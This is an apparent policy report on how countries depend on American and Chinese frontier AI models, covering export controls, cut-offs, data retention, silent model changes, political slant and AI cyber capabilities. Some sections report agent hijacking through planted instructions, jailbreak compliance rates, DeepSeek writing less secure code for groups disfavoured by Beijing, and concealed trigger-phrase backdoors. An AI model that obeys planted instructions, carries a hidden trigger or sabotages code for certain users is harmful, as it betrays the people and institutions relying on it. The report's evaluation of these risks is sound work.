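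The first group appears to have been entirely or mostly American. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI planned to add more customers a week later, including some international partners, and that its executives could not share details of how the White House was approving customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July and that OpenAI released the model the next day, so the public waited 13 days.

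The government did not need a legal order this time. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other company, and that the review is therefore voluntary in name only. The think tank is left-leaning and opposes the administration, but the order of events supports its argument. OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed the plan two weeks after the controls on Anthropic. It makes little practical difference to a foreign customer whether the company was obeying an order or a request.

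The White House finished its detailed framework for these reviews in August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers store a model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review and keep detailed logs of who uses it. "Trusted partners" can get early access, but it is unclear whether any foreign government qualifies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says that allies outside the process must guess how it works. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in October, and that it was still unclear whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

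This secrecy matters most for cyber defence. American power companies with early access to a new model can start fixing their software while foreign companies wait, not knowing whether their governments could get them access sooner.

### The rules in December 2026

On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department introduced a new rule on advanced chips and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip power. That is about 760 H100 chips at Nvidia's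 rated speeds, so the rule can apply to a small data centre.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the department sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Sales to American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the seller reports them. The department says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Under these rules, even if Malaysia relied on open-weight models, it would still need American permission to buy the best chips to run them.

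| Measure | What it controls | Which foreigners it affects | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Advanced chips and closed weights | Depends on the country's tier | Rescinded without ever taking practical effect |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | All use of two models | All foreign nationals | Lifted on 30 June |
| Review framework, August 2026 | Early access to new closed models | Those outside the approved group, until release | In use but unpublished |
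| Chip rule, November 2026 | Advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies use remotely | Mainly Chinese companies and buyers in five countries | In force |

As of December 2026, no published American rule stops an ordinary user in an allied country from using a generally available frontier model. The licence under the new rule covers the chips, so the department did not need to claim that remote use is an export. But it has not withdrawn that claim, and it can still send another is-informed letter.

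### China's power over its own models

China could do something similar. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and services as well as goods, and its commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministry added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, along with some speech and language technologies. This gave Beijing a say in the sale. In January 2026 the ministry announced that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with export-control law. Manus is an AI agent company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore.

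Both cases concerned the sale of a business, not its customers' access. China does not appear to have ordered a company to cut foreign users off from a language model or to stop publishing weights. It has had good reason not to, since many governments would not trust Chinese companies with their data, and open weights help those companies win foreign users anyway. That reason could weaken if a Chinese model became the best in the world, or if Beijing came to see some model's abilities as too dangerous to give away.

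If China cut off access, a country could keep running its own copies of open-weight models, but without new versions they would soon fall behind. The US government could also make Chinese models harder to use. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American review framework does not restrict open models after release, but that a separate dispute over limiting the use of Chinese ones was continuing. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that people commonly underestimate both how well open weights protect against a cut-off and how politically exposed they are.

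### Network hubs as leverage

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gives the standard account of this kind of power. Traffic in global networks usually concentrates in a few hubs, because banks want to use the payment system that other banks use and internet companies gain from connecting where others connect. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and shut out those who depend on it (the "chokepoint effect").

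Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, under US pressure and a new EU regulation, SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks, which badly damaged Iran's foreign trade.

Frontier AI fits most of this account. Three American companies make most of the leading models, and the US government has authority over all three and can use export-control law to cut off access in an afternoon. The US is in one way better placed than it was with SWIFT. It needed European help to exclude Iran from SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, but it needed no outside help to switch off Fable 5.

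Users can replace an AI model more easily than a bank can replace SWIFT. A bank that loses SWIFT cannot get the same service elsewhere, because the other banks are all on SWIFT. A user who loses Claude can switch to Gemini or Kimi and get useful answers the same day, since a model's value to one user depends little on who else uses it. American control therefore gives Washington strong leverage only for tasks that other models cannot do. That leverage grows if Washington restricts all the American companies together, and shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

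Farrell and Newman were also writing about coercion, in which a state uses its position to make another state do something. In June, the US government made no demand of any foreign government. The episode showed that the US government can close the chokepoint, but not that anyone in Washington intends to use it against allies.

### Does restriction work for the producer state?

The risk to a country that relies on foreign models depends partly on whether cutting off access serves the producing country's interests, because governments are more likely to repeat a policy that works. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser oppose the controls but also present the case for them. If the safeguards on a model as capable as Mythos failed, a hostile group could gain a real advantage in attacking fragile financial systems and infrastructure.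 A government that cannot tell which foreign users are hostile might reasonably block them all until the company fixes the safeguards.

Some critics object that controls on software fail, usually citing the encryption controls of the 1990s. For much of that decade the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only products with short keys of up to 40 bits, so Netscape offered a strong version of its browser to Americans and a weak one to foreigners. In 1995 a researcher in France, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the weak version in eight days using computers at his institute. Supporters of the American encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back in. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35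 other countries. The government abandoned most of the controls in 2000.

The comparison with encryption holds for open weights but not for closed models. Encryption depended on published mathematics, so a competent programmer anywhere could write a working version. A closed frontier model is very expensive to train, and its developer keeps the weights on guarded machines. In June, people who had lost access to Fable 5 could not recover it by scanning a book. Cutting off a closed model takes effect at once and stays effective until someone else has an equally good model.

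Epoch AI estimates that freely available models take months to catch up with the best closed models in cybersecurity, and a July test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 supports the existence of a gap. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in widely used browser software, and it achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of them. The best closed models averaged 20, though the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards. A restriction can give defenders about half a year to repair their systems. But it makes no sense if freely available models can already do what it is meant to prevent, as Anthropic maintains is the case with the June bypass.

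The other objection is that controls drive allies to Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the June order and advertised its "borderless access". A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on an Alibaba model. They add that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

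This evidence is weaker than it looks. Models take too long to build for the order to have influenced more than the timing and marketing of those releases. The rise on OpenRouter began long before June, and the site mostly serves developers, who choose models largely on price. American companies, which do not fear an American cut-off, have also been adopting Chinese models because of price. In Graylin and Rosenwasser's example from Japan, the Tokyo company Sakana promoted its own system, not a Chinese one, as free from the risk of export controls. The order probably gave many organisations a reason to arrange a second supplier, but there is little sign so far that it led many of them to stop using American models.

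A short restriction on a new and dangerous ability can work and does the United States little harm. A long restriction, or one covering everyday uses, would lose American companies foreign revenue and give their competitors time to catch up. A dependent state should therefore expect Washington to be more willing to impose a short, narrow restriction than a long or broad one.

### Was June an aberration?

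Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The facts support this, since the government was reacting to a specific report, Americans lost the models too, and the controls ended in under three weeks. Anthropic and the government also had an unusual history. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that Anthropic was already in litigation with the administration over a separate dispute, and that it had to disable the model within 24 hours of another company's complaint. The government might have dealt informally with a supplier on better terms with the White House.

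Within two weeks of the June order, the government also restricted OpenAI's next model, through something closer to a phone call than a formal order. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, so this is the best reason to doubt that June was a one-off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, interprets the June order as part of a broader shift in which governments decide who may use frontier models as a matter of national security rather than open politics. The August framework then made pre-release review a standing practice. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the United States still has no trusted, standard process for judging these risks and no proportionate remedies, so officials resort to emergency controls and private pressure. If he is right, another scare could easily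 lead to another abrupt order.

Both sides are partly right because they are talking about different events. Delaying foreign access to new models is now a normal part of American policy. A model already in use has been suddenly withdrawn once. No second case is publicly known between July and early December, although the American companies have released several stronger models since the first. The United States has never singled out an allied country for a long cut-off from every American model.

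These events also differ greatly in how much harm they would do. If something like the June order happened every year, foreign users would still have the newest model about 95% of the time and a slightly older one for the rest. That would be a good reason for a hospital or grid operator to keep a fallback model ready, but a poor reason for a country to decline frontier models altogether. A long, targeted cut-off could justify much more expensive precautions, but the June order is only indirect evidence about whether one would happen. It removed any doubt that Washington has the technical means to cut off access and is willing to use an untested legal theory in an emergency. Whether Washington would ever do this to an ally in a dispute over trade or territory depends on politics, which a government in Stockholm or Brasília has to judge for itself. Proposals for assured access, meaning a negotiated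 promise that a model will stay available, aim to reduce that uncertainty.

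## What else can a foreign supplier see, change or refuse?

Even while a country has access to a foreign model, the supplier sets the price, stores what people type, changes how the model behaves and decides who may use it. These powers attract less attention than the power to cut off access, but they affect a ministry's everyday work.

### Price, rationing and cut-off

Anton Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, sorts the risks to an importing country into three levels and proposes a different remedy for each.

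The mildest risk is overcharging. Once a customer can't easily leave, the supplier can raise its rates or stop including its strongest model in the contract. The remedy is competition, which a government can preserve by refusing data-centre deals that tie it to one developer and by building its software so that it can switch models.

A foreign supplier can also ration access. Every answer uses computing power that the supplier could use for something else, so in a shortage it may slow service to foreign customers in order to serve domestic ones or train its next model. Leicht compares this to the oil cartel OPEC, except that countries can't stockpile AI answers as they can oil. To protect itself, a country can buy from several suppliers with data centres in different places, or build enough computing power at home, which is expensive.

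The most serious risk is a complete loss of access, as in June 2026. Leicht recommends preparing for this with secure domestic infrastructure for national security work and a fallback developer in an allied country, such as the French company Mistral. He doesn't think any country can afford complete protection.

These distinctions help a government avoid paying for the wrong remedy. A contract with a second American supplier keeps prices down but gives no protection against an order that covers every American company. Building a national model is far too expensive a response to a higher subscription fee. Leicht's preference for import deals is unsurprising, since he also co-wrote a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, but his levels are useful even to people who reject that preference.

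So far there is little sign of overcharging. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, the same as its predecessor, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). (A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word.) Anthropic also cut by 75% the charge for rereading material the model has already processed. Businesses' total bills have nevertheless risen steeply (Albergotti, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, 2026), so a finance ministry could overrun its AI budget even if no supplier raised its rates. No supplier is publicly known to have rationed a whole country's access.

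### American law and data stored abroad

The US CLOUD Act of March 2018 lets American authorities compel a technology company to hand over data in its "possession, custody or control", wherever the data is stored. In *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate, Richard (2025) explains that the Act also covers American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and even foreign companies with American customers. To get the content of communications, investigators need a warrant from an American judge, who must find reasonable grounds to expect that it will provide evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction.

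A ministry probably has more to fear from two other American powers, which cover intelligence rather than crime. A trade ministry's negotiating position, for example, is an obvious target for intelligence agencies but isn't evidence of a crime. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without an individual warrant. Executive Order 12333 authorises intelligence collection abroad, including in bulk. Richard points out that Chinese law has a similar reach, since a 2017 act obliges companies and citizens to assist the intelligence services and authorises those services to work inside and outside China.

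On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's explicit authorisation. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee that", according to it-daily's *Legal Director confirmed*. heise online's *Not sovereign* explains that the question concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body that serves French schools and town halls.

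Eleven months later, representatives of American cloud companies testified under oath at another inquiry. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the president of Microsoft France, Corine de Bilbao, said that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities and that it contests every request in court. This is compatible with Carniaux's refusal to promise anything about the future, because de Bilbao was describing the past. An AWS representative said that no request, including secret ones, had led the company to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Google's representative said that American rules prevented the company from discussing FISA requests beyond publishing broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

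The record is therefore reassuring about criminal investigations, but outsiders can hardly check what happens under intelligence law. Richard reports that France's cybersecurity agency considers encryption insufficient, partly because customers usually keep the keys in the cloud too. AI adds a further problem because a model ordinarily has to work on readable text. A ministry can encrypt a stored file with its own key, but it has to decrypt the file before a model can summarise it.

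France's answer is SecNumCloud, a security certification that excludes suppliers subject to foreign laws of this kind. Certified services cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's uncertified ones.

### What Anthropic's 30-day rule means for a ministry

A court order can only reach data that still exists, so some organisations had negotiated "zero data retention", under which the supplier keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required 30 days' retention on every platform. This overrode existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

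The stated purpose was to detect misuse that can't be seen in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a tamper-proof log records their access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

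For a ministry with 5,000 staff, this means an American company always holds the past month's drafts, legal questions and half-formed policy ideas. Together these could reveal more than the finished documents, because people ask a chatbot about things they have not yet decided. An American order could require Anthropic to hand over all of it or keep it for longer.

Buying access through a cloud company changes who holds the data. An AWS announcement reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS* says AWS keeps the prompts for its own safety review and need not share them with Anthropic. But AWS is also American, so the same laws apply.

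Large customers objected to the rule. Willing's (2026) *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model, and that many banks, hospitals and law firms could not adopt it. In September, Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys, and have their staff review anything suspicious, although Anthropic's automated systems still analyse the traffic.

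This is an improvement, but it does not free a ministry from American jurisdiction, because the storage services that Anthropic names belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The change is also incomplete, since Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5.2, the version released in November. Eligible customers can have zero retention while the new system rolls out, but Anthropic may withdraw that option. A ministry that wants the old terms permanently can keep them by using an older Claude model.

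### How a supplier can change a model's behaviour

A supplier can change a model by training it further, for example by rewarding it for answering some questions and refusing others. The supplier can also release a new version under the same product name, so a benefits office that tested its assistant in May could be running a different model in June.

A supplier can change a model's behaviour more quickly through hidden instructions. Its software usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions for the model, before the user's question. Users normally don't see this text, and the supplier can rewrite it in minutes. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users noticed because the replies were so strange, but they might have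 missed a slight preference for one side in a trade dispute.

Finally, the supplier can send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic did this at the launch of Fable 5 when users asked for help with advanced AI development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company had disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document but did not notify users when it happened. AI researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic apologised and promised a visible notice each time. It kept the restriction, partly for national security reasons. A spokesperson said that the United States and its allies had an edge in AI chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards stopped adversaries from using Claude to erode that edge.

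Anthropic says the restriction doesn't affect the vast majority of coding work, and its reference to allies suggests that it wasn't targeting European governments. Still, for a short time, an engineer on a national AI project could have received a worse answer without knowing it. The episode also shows that public criticism works well once people find out about a restriction.

### Political slant and censorship

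The most detailed government tests of political slant come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

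The underlying figures are less alarming than the ratio suggests. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 went along with Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which used a larger set of questions, also found a difference between languages. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. A Mexican ministry working in Spanish would therefore encounter much less censorship than a school in Singapore that teaches in Chinese.

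CAISI also found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. It tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick to bypass the safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. For a ministry that wants agents to handle its email, these results matter more than the political findings. However, they are more than a year old, and DeepSeek has since released newer models.

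CAISI's work had an openly political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In France or Brazil, that warning could apply to American models too. The results may still be right, but the benchmark tested for Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it cannot detect an American slant.

### Insecure code under political triggers

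*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether politics could affect the computer code that AI models write. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as a bank, a company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They sent each combination to DeepSeek-R1 five times, 30,250 prompts in all, and did the same with other models.

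When prompts didn't say who or what the code was for, DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19% of cases, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied.

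In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site worked and had a password system, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every repeated attempt had serious flaws, whereas a website for a football fan club had much milder ones.

The Tibet figure on its own is weak evidence. Each description produced about 250 answers, so about 68 were flawed with the Tibet description and about 48 without it. Among 121 descriptions, a few gaps of that size would appear by chance. An AI model also graded the answers, although it identified flawed code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a person checked. The wider pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found significantly worse code for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, the subjects one would expect if political training were responsible. The refusals are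 also too frequent to be an accident.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately taught its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training for political loyalty gave the model negative associations with certain groups, and that these affected unrelated work. The flaw exposes users equally whether or not DeepSeek intended it. The researchers tested the raw weights, without DeepSeek's app, so a ministry running the model on its own machines would still get the behaviour.

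### Who tests American models?

Western researchers have tested American models extensively, but seldom for the same faults. Until 2026, the published work of Britain's AI Security Institute covered only American systems, according to Just Security, but it mostly concerned dangerous abilities and safeguards. CrowdStrike included Western models for comparison, but most of its political triggers were subjects sensitive to Beijing. Nobody appears to have published an equally large study of whether an American model writes worse code for users such as an Iranian hospital or a Cuban bank.

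There is more evidence on political values. In 2024, researchers led by Maarten Buyl at Ghent University had models from several countries describe thousands of political figures, then scored how favourable the descriptions were. Western and Chinese models described different figures favourably, Western models also differed among themselves, and the same model could describe a person differently in English and in Chinese. American models therefore have political leanings too, though a leaning is different from a refusal to discuss a subject the state has forbidden. It would be sensible for a third country to test every foreign model on the country's own disputes and in its own languages, because the American and Chinese governments have little reason to check how a model describes, for example, the border between Peru and Chile.

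### Which customers and uses suppliers refuse

Every major supplier has a usage policy, which forbids some uses and lets the company suspend customers who break it. Some rules protect the public, such as those against designing weapons, while others protect the supplier. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to create competing AI systems and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, calls this standard across the industry. The rule could obstruct a government that wants to use the best foreign model to help build a national one.

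These rules also apply to governments. Anthropic would not give even the US Department of Defense unrestricted use of Claude, and a small foreign ministry has far less bargaining power. Many citizens may prefer the company's limits to their government's wishes. The sovereignty objection is that a foreign company makes the decision and the country's voters cannot change it.

Some models are not on general sale. Mythos 5.1, like its predecessor, is available only to partners Anthropic has vetted, in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. A national cyber agency cannot buy it without Anthropic's approval.

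Suppliers also exclude customers by location. Some people in China get around the American companies' restrictions by disguising their location, RTÉ reports. Chinese companies could also subscribe through subsidiaries in other countries until Anthropic banned majority-Chinese-owned firms. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says the ban covers both direct and indirect ownership. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude's answers to train rival models.

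The ownership rule affects companies in other countries. On its wording, it covers Volvo Cars in Gothenburg, because the Chinese group Geely owns most of its shares. Unless Anthropic makes an exception, one of Sweden's largest manufacturers cannot use its models, and the Swedish government has no part in the decision. Volvo could use another supplier, as long as the other American companies do not adopt the same rule.

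### What running the weights at home removes

A country that runs a model on its own machines avoids many of these risks, but how many depends on whether the weights are open or licensed.

| Risk | Licensed closed model at home | Open weights at home |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | Remains, when the licence comes up for renewal | Removed for the model, though not for chips and electricity |
| Rationed supply | Removed, if the country has enough computing power | Removed, on the same condition |
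| Foreign orders for data | Removed, if the operator is outside foreign jurisdiction | Removed, on the same condition |
| Silent changes to the model | Removed until the operator installs a new version | Removed until the operator installs a new version |
| Usage rules | Remains, through the licence | Mostly removed, since the developer cannot switch off a copy |
| Exclusion by ownership or location | Remains | Removed in practice once the weights are public |
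| Trained-in slant or security flaws | Remains | Remains, but the operator can retrain the model |

Retraining may remove some political slant. In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a technique called distillation. It then asked both models 152 pairs of questions, each pairing a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention it. The censorship had not carried over to the new model. For example, DeepSeek's model claimed that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Albergotti notes that the study covered only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship hadn't carried over. The study also tested political answers, not code, so it doesn't show whether retraining would remove the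 flaws that CrowdStrike found.

American officials also worry about deliberate back doors, such as a model trained to leak information when it meets a secret phrase. Albergotti reports that nobody has produced solid evidence of one in a Chinese model, but a tester who doesn't know the phrase could easily miss it. CrowdStrike found its triggers by guessing which subjects would offend Beijing, and a competent saboteur would choose something harder to guess. A ministry can limit the damage by having people review the model's code and by denying its agents access to passwords and outside networks. It can also test its own copy for as long as it likes, because the copy won't change between tests. With an online service, it has to start again whenever the supplier changes the model, and it may not know when that happens.

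## What do frontier models make possible that earlier models did not?

In 2026, frontier models achieved several results that earlier models could not have and that human experts had failed to reach, most clearly in mathematics and cryptography. In security testing and programming, the models mostly do familiar work faster and more cheaply, though this can matter just as much to a country with few experts.

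### A test for new activities

A frontier model makes an activity possible for a country if the country could not have done it with any amount of earlier AI or available expert labour it could afford. Otherwise, the model only speeds up something the country could already do.

The test includes the word "affordable" because almost anything looks possible with unlimited money, and "available" because expertise is spread unevenly. Britain has a whole industry of people who test computer systems for weaknesses, while a small island state may have only a handful, so a model that is a convenience in Britain can give the island state a new ability. Time matters too, since experts who need a year to find a flaw can't help if the attack comes sooner.

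The test shows only whether a government could make up for declining the models by hiring people or running more of an older model. It does not measure value, since a speed-up can save billions and a new activity can be useless.

### Breaking into a practice network

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported how well AI models could attack a simulated company. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times more attack steps than the best model from eighteen months earlier, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A full attempt cost about £65. The best models got more than halfway through the attack, but no public model completed it.

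*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of seven models on two practice networks. One requires a 32-step attack on a company, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The models completed more steps with more computing power, but each tenfold increase added only roughly the same number of steps, so running an old model for longer is an expensive way to match a new one.

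In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, beat the March result by completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. AISI reports that a later version of the same model completed them in six of ten and finished the industrial network, which no model had done before, in three of ten.

Human experts can do this work too. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) calculated that the April version of Mythos Preview cost about $2,900 to $3,500 per successful attack, because most attempts failed, while an expert would need 14 hours and charge $1,750 to $2,625. But Woodward and Rogoyski put the expert's time at about 20 hours, which would make the costs roughly equal. The later version's higher success rate would also halve the AI's cost per successful attack if each attempt cost the same.

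By the test above, this activity is not new to Britain. Testing 1,000 public bodies this way, at 14 to 20 hours each, would take eight to twelve specialists about a year, and Britain can find that many. Paul Chichester, a senior NCSC official, also described a speed-up, saying that frontier models were finding weaknesses in government systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*). The same tests could be new in a country with no such specialists to hire.

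Tests on practice networks also overstate what an attacker could do. The NCSC noted that current models attack noisily, so defenders can detect them fairly easily. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates. A country can fix those weaknesses without a frontier model.

### Finding flaws in software

Anthropic reported in April that its Mythos Preview model, working on its own, had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale but started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source developers use the model to find flaws in important software.

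Outsiders can check only part of this work. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products privately, but Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 2 November, Mythos Preview and other Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087, some of them not independently reviewed, to the maintainers of 680 projects.

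AI models were already finding software flaws before Mythos. In early 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. The same model had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in other well-tested software. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, points to a flaw that another firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

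Mythos therefore looks like a large improvement on a model only a few months older. The gains over a longer period are much larger. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding known flaws, the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Human experts could probably have found most of these flaws one at a time, but no ordinary country could have put enough experts on hundreds of projects at once, so searching this widely is new. The benefit still depends on what people do with the results.

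### Finding is faster than fixing

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that seven months into Glasswing, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed.

Anthropic counts 629 repairs, about 12% of the flaws it had reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic counts every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counts only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of how much software maintainers have repaired. Even so, most of the reported flaws had no known fix, and a released fix protects only the users who install it.

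Many reports also waste the maintainers' time. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data for a vast number of devices and websites, published 34 reports from Anthropic. They had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had also withdrawn 419 findings from its ledger and marked about 1,650 as duplicates. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue.

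VulnCheck's other criticism is less persuasive. It tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, found that attackers had used only two, and cites this as a reason to doubt that the flaws are dangerous. But Glasswing is meant to get flaws repaired before attackers use them, so a low number would also be expected if it were working.

For a country deciding whether to buy access, the shortage of human reviewers matters more than the exact repair rate. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its own pace. A ministry that used a frontier model to scan all its software could get thousands of plausible reports of security flaws but have a security team that can check only a few dozen a month.

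### Weaknesses in cryptography

The evidence for a new activity is stronger in cryptography. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website is genuine. Its designers built it to resist quantum computers, which could one day break today's schemes. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

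In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the researcher who worked with the model as a theoretical computer scientist with no expertise in this kind of cryptography. The researcher mostly managed the project, for example by advising the model on how to keep track of its ideas.

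The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Experts had estimated that recovering a secret key for the smallest version would take 2⁶⁴ operations. Mythos Preview's attack takes 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of what made HAWK attractive. Nobody had deployed the scheme, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

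Anthropic has an interest in making its model look impressive, but this result is easy to check. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the attack code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key.

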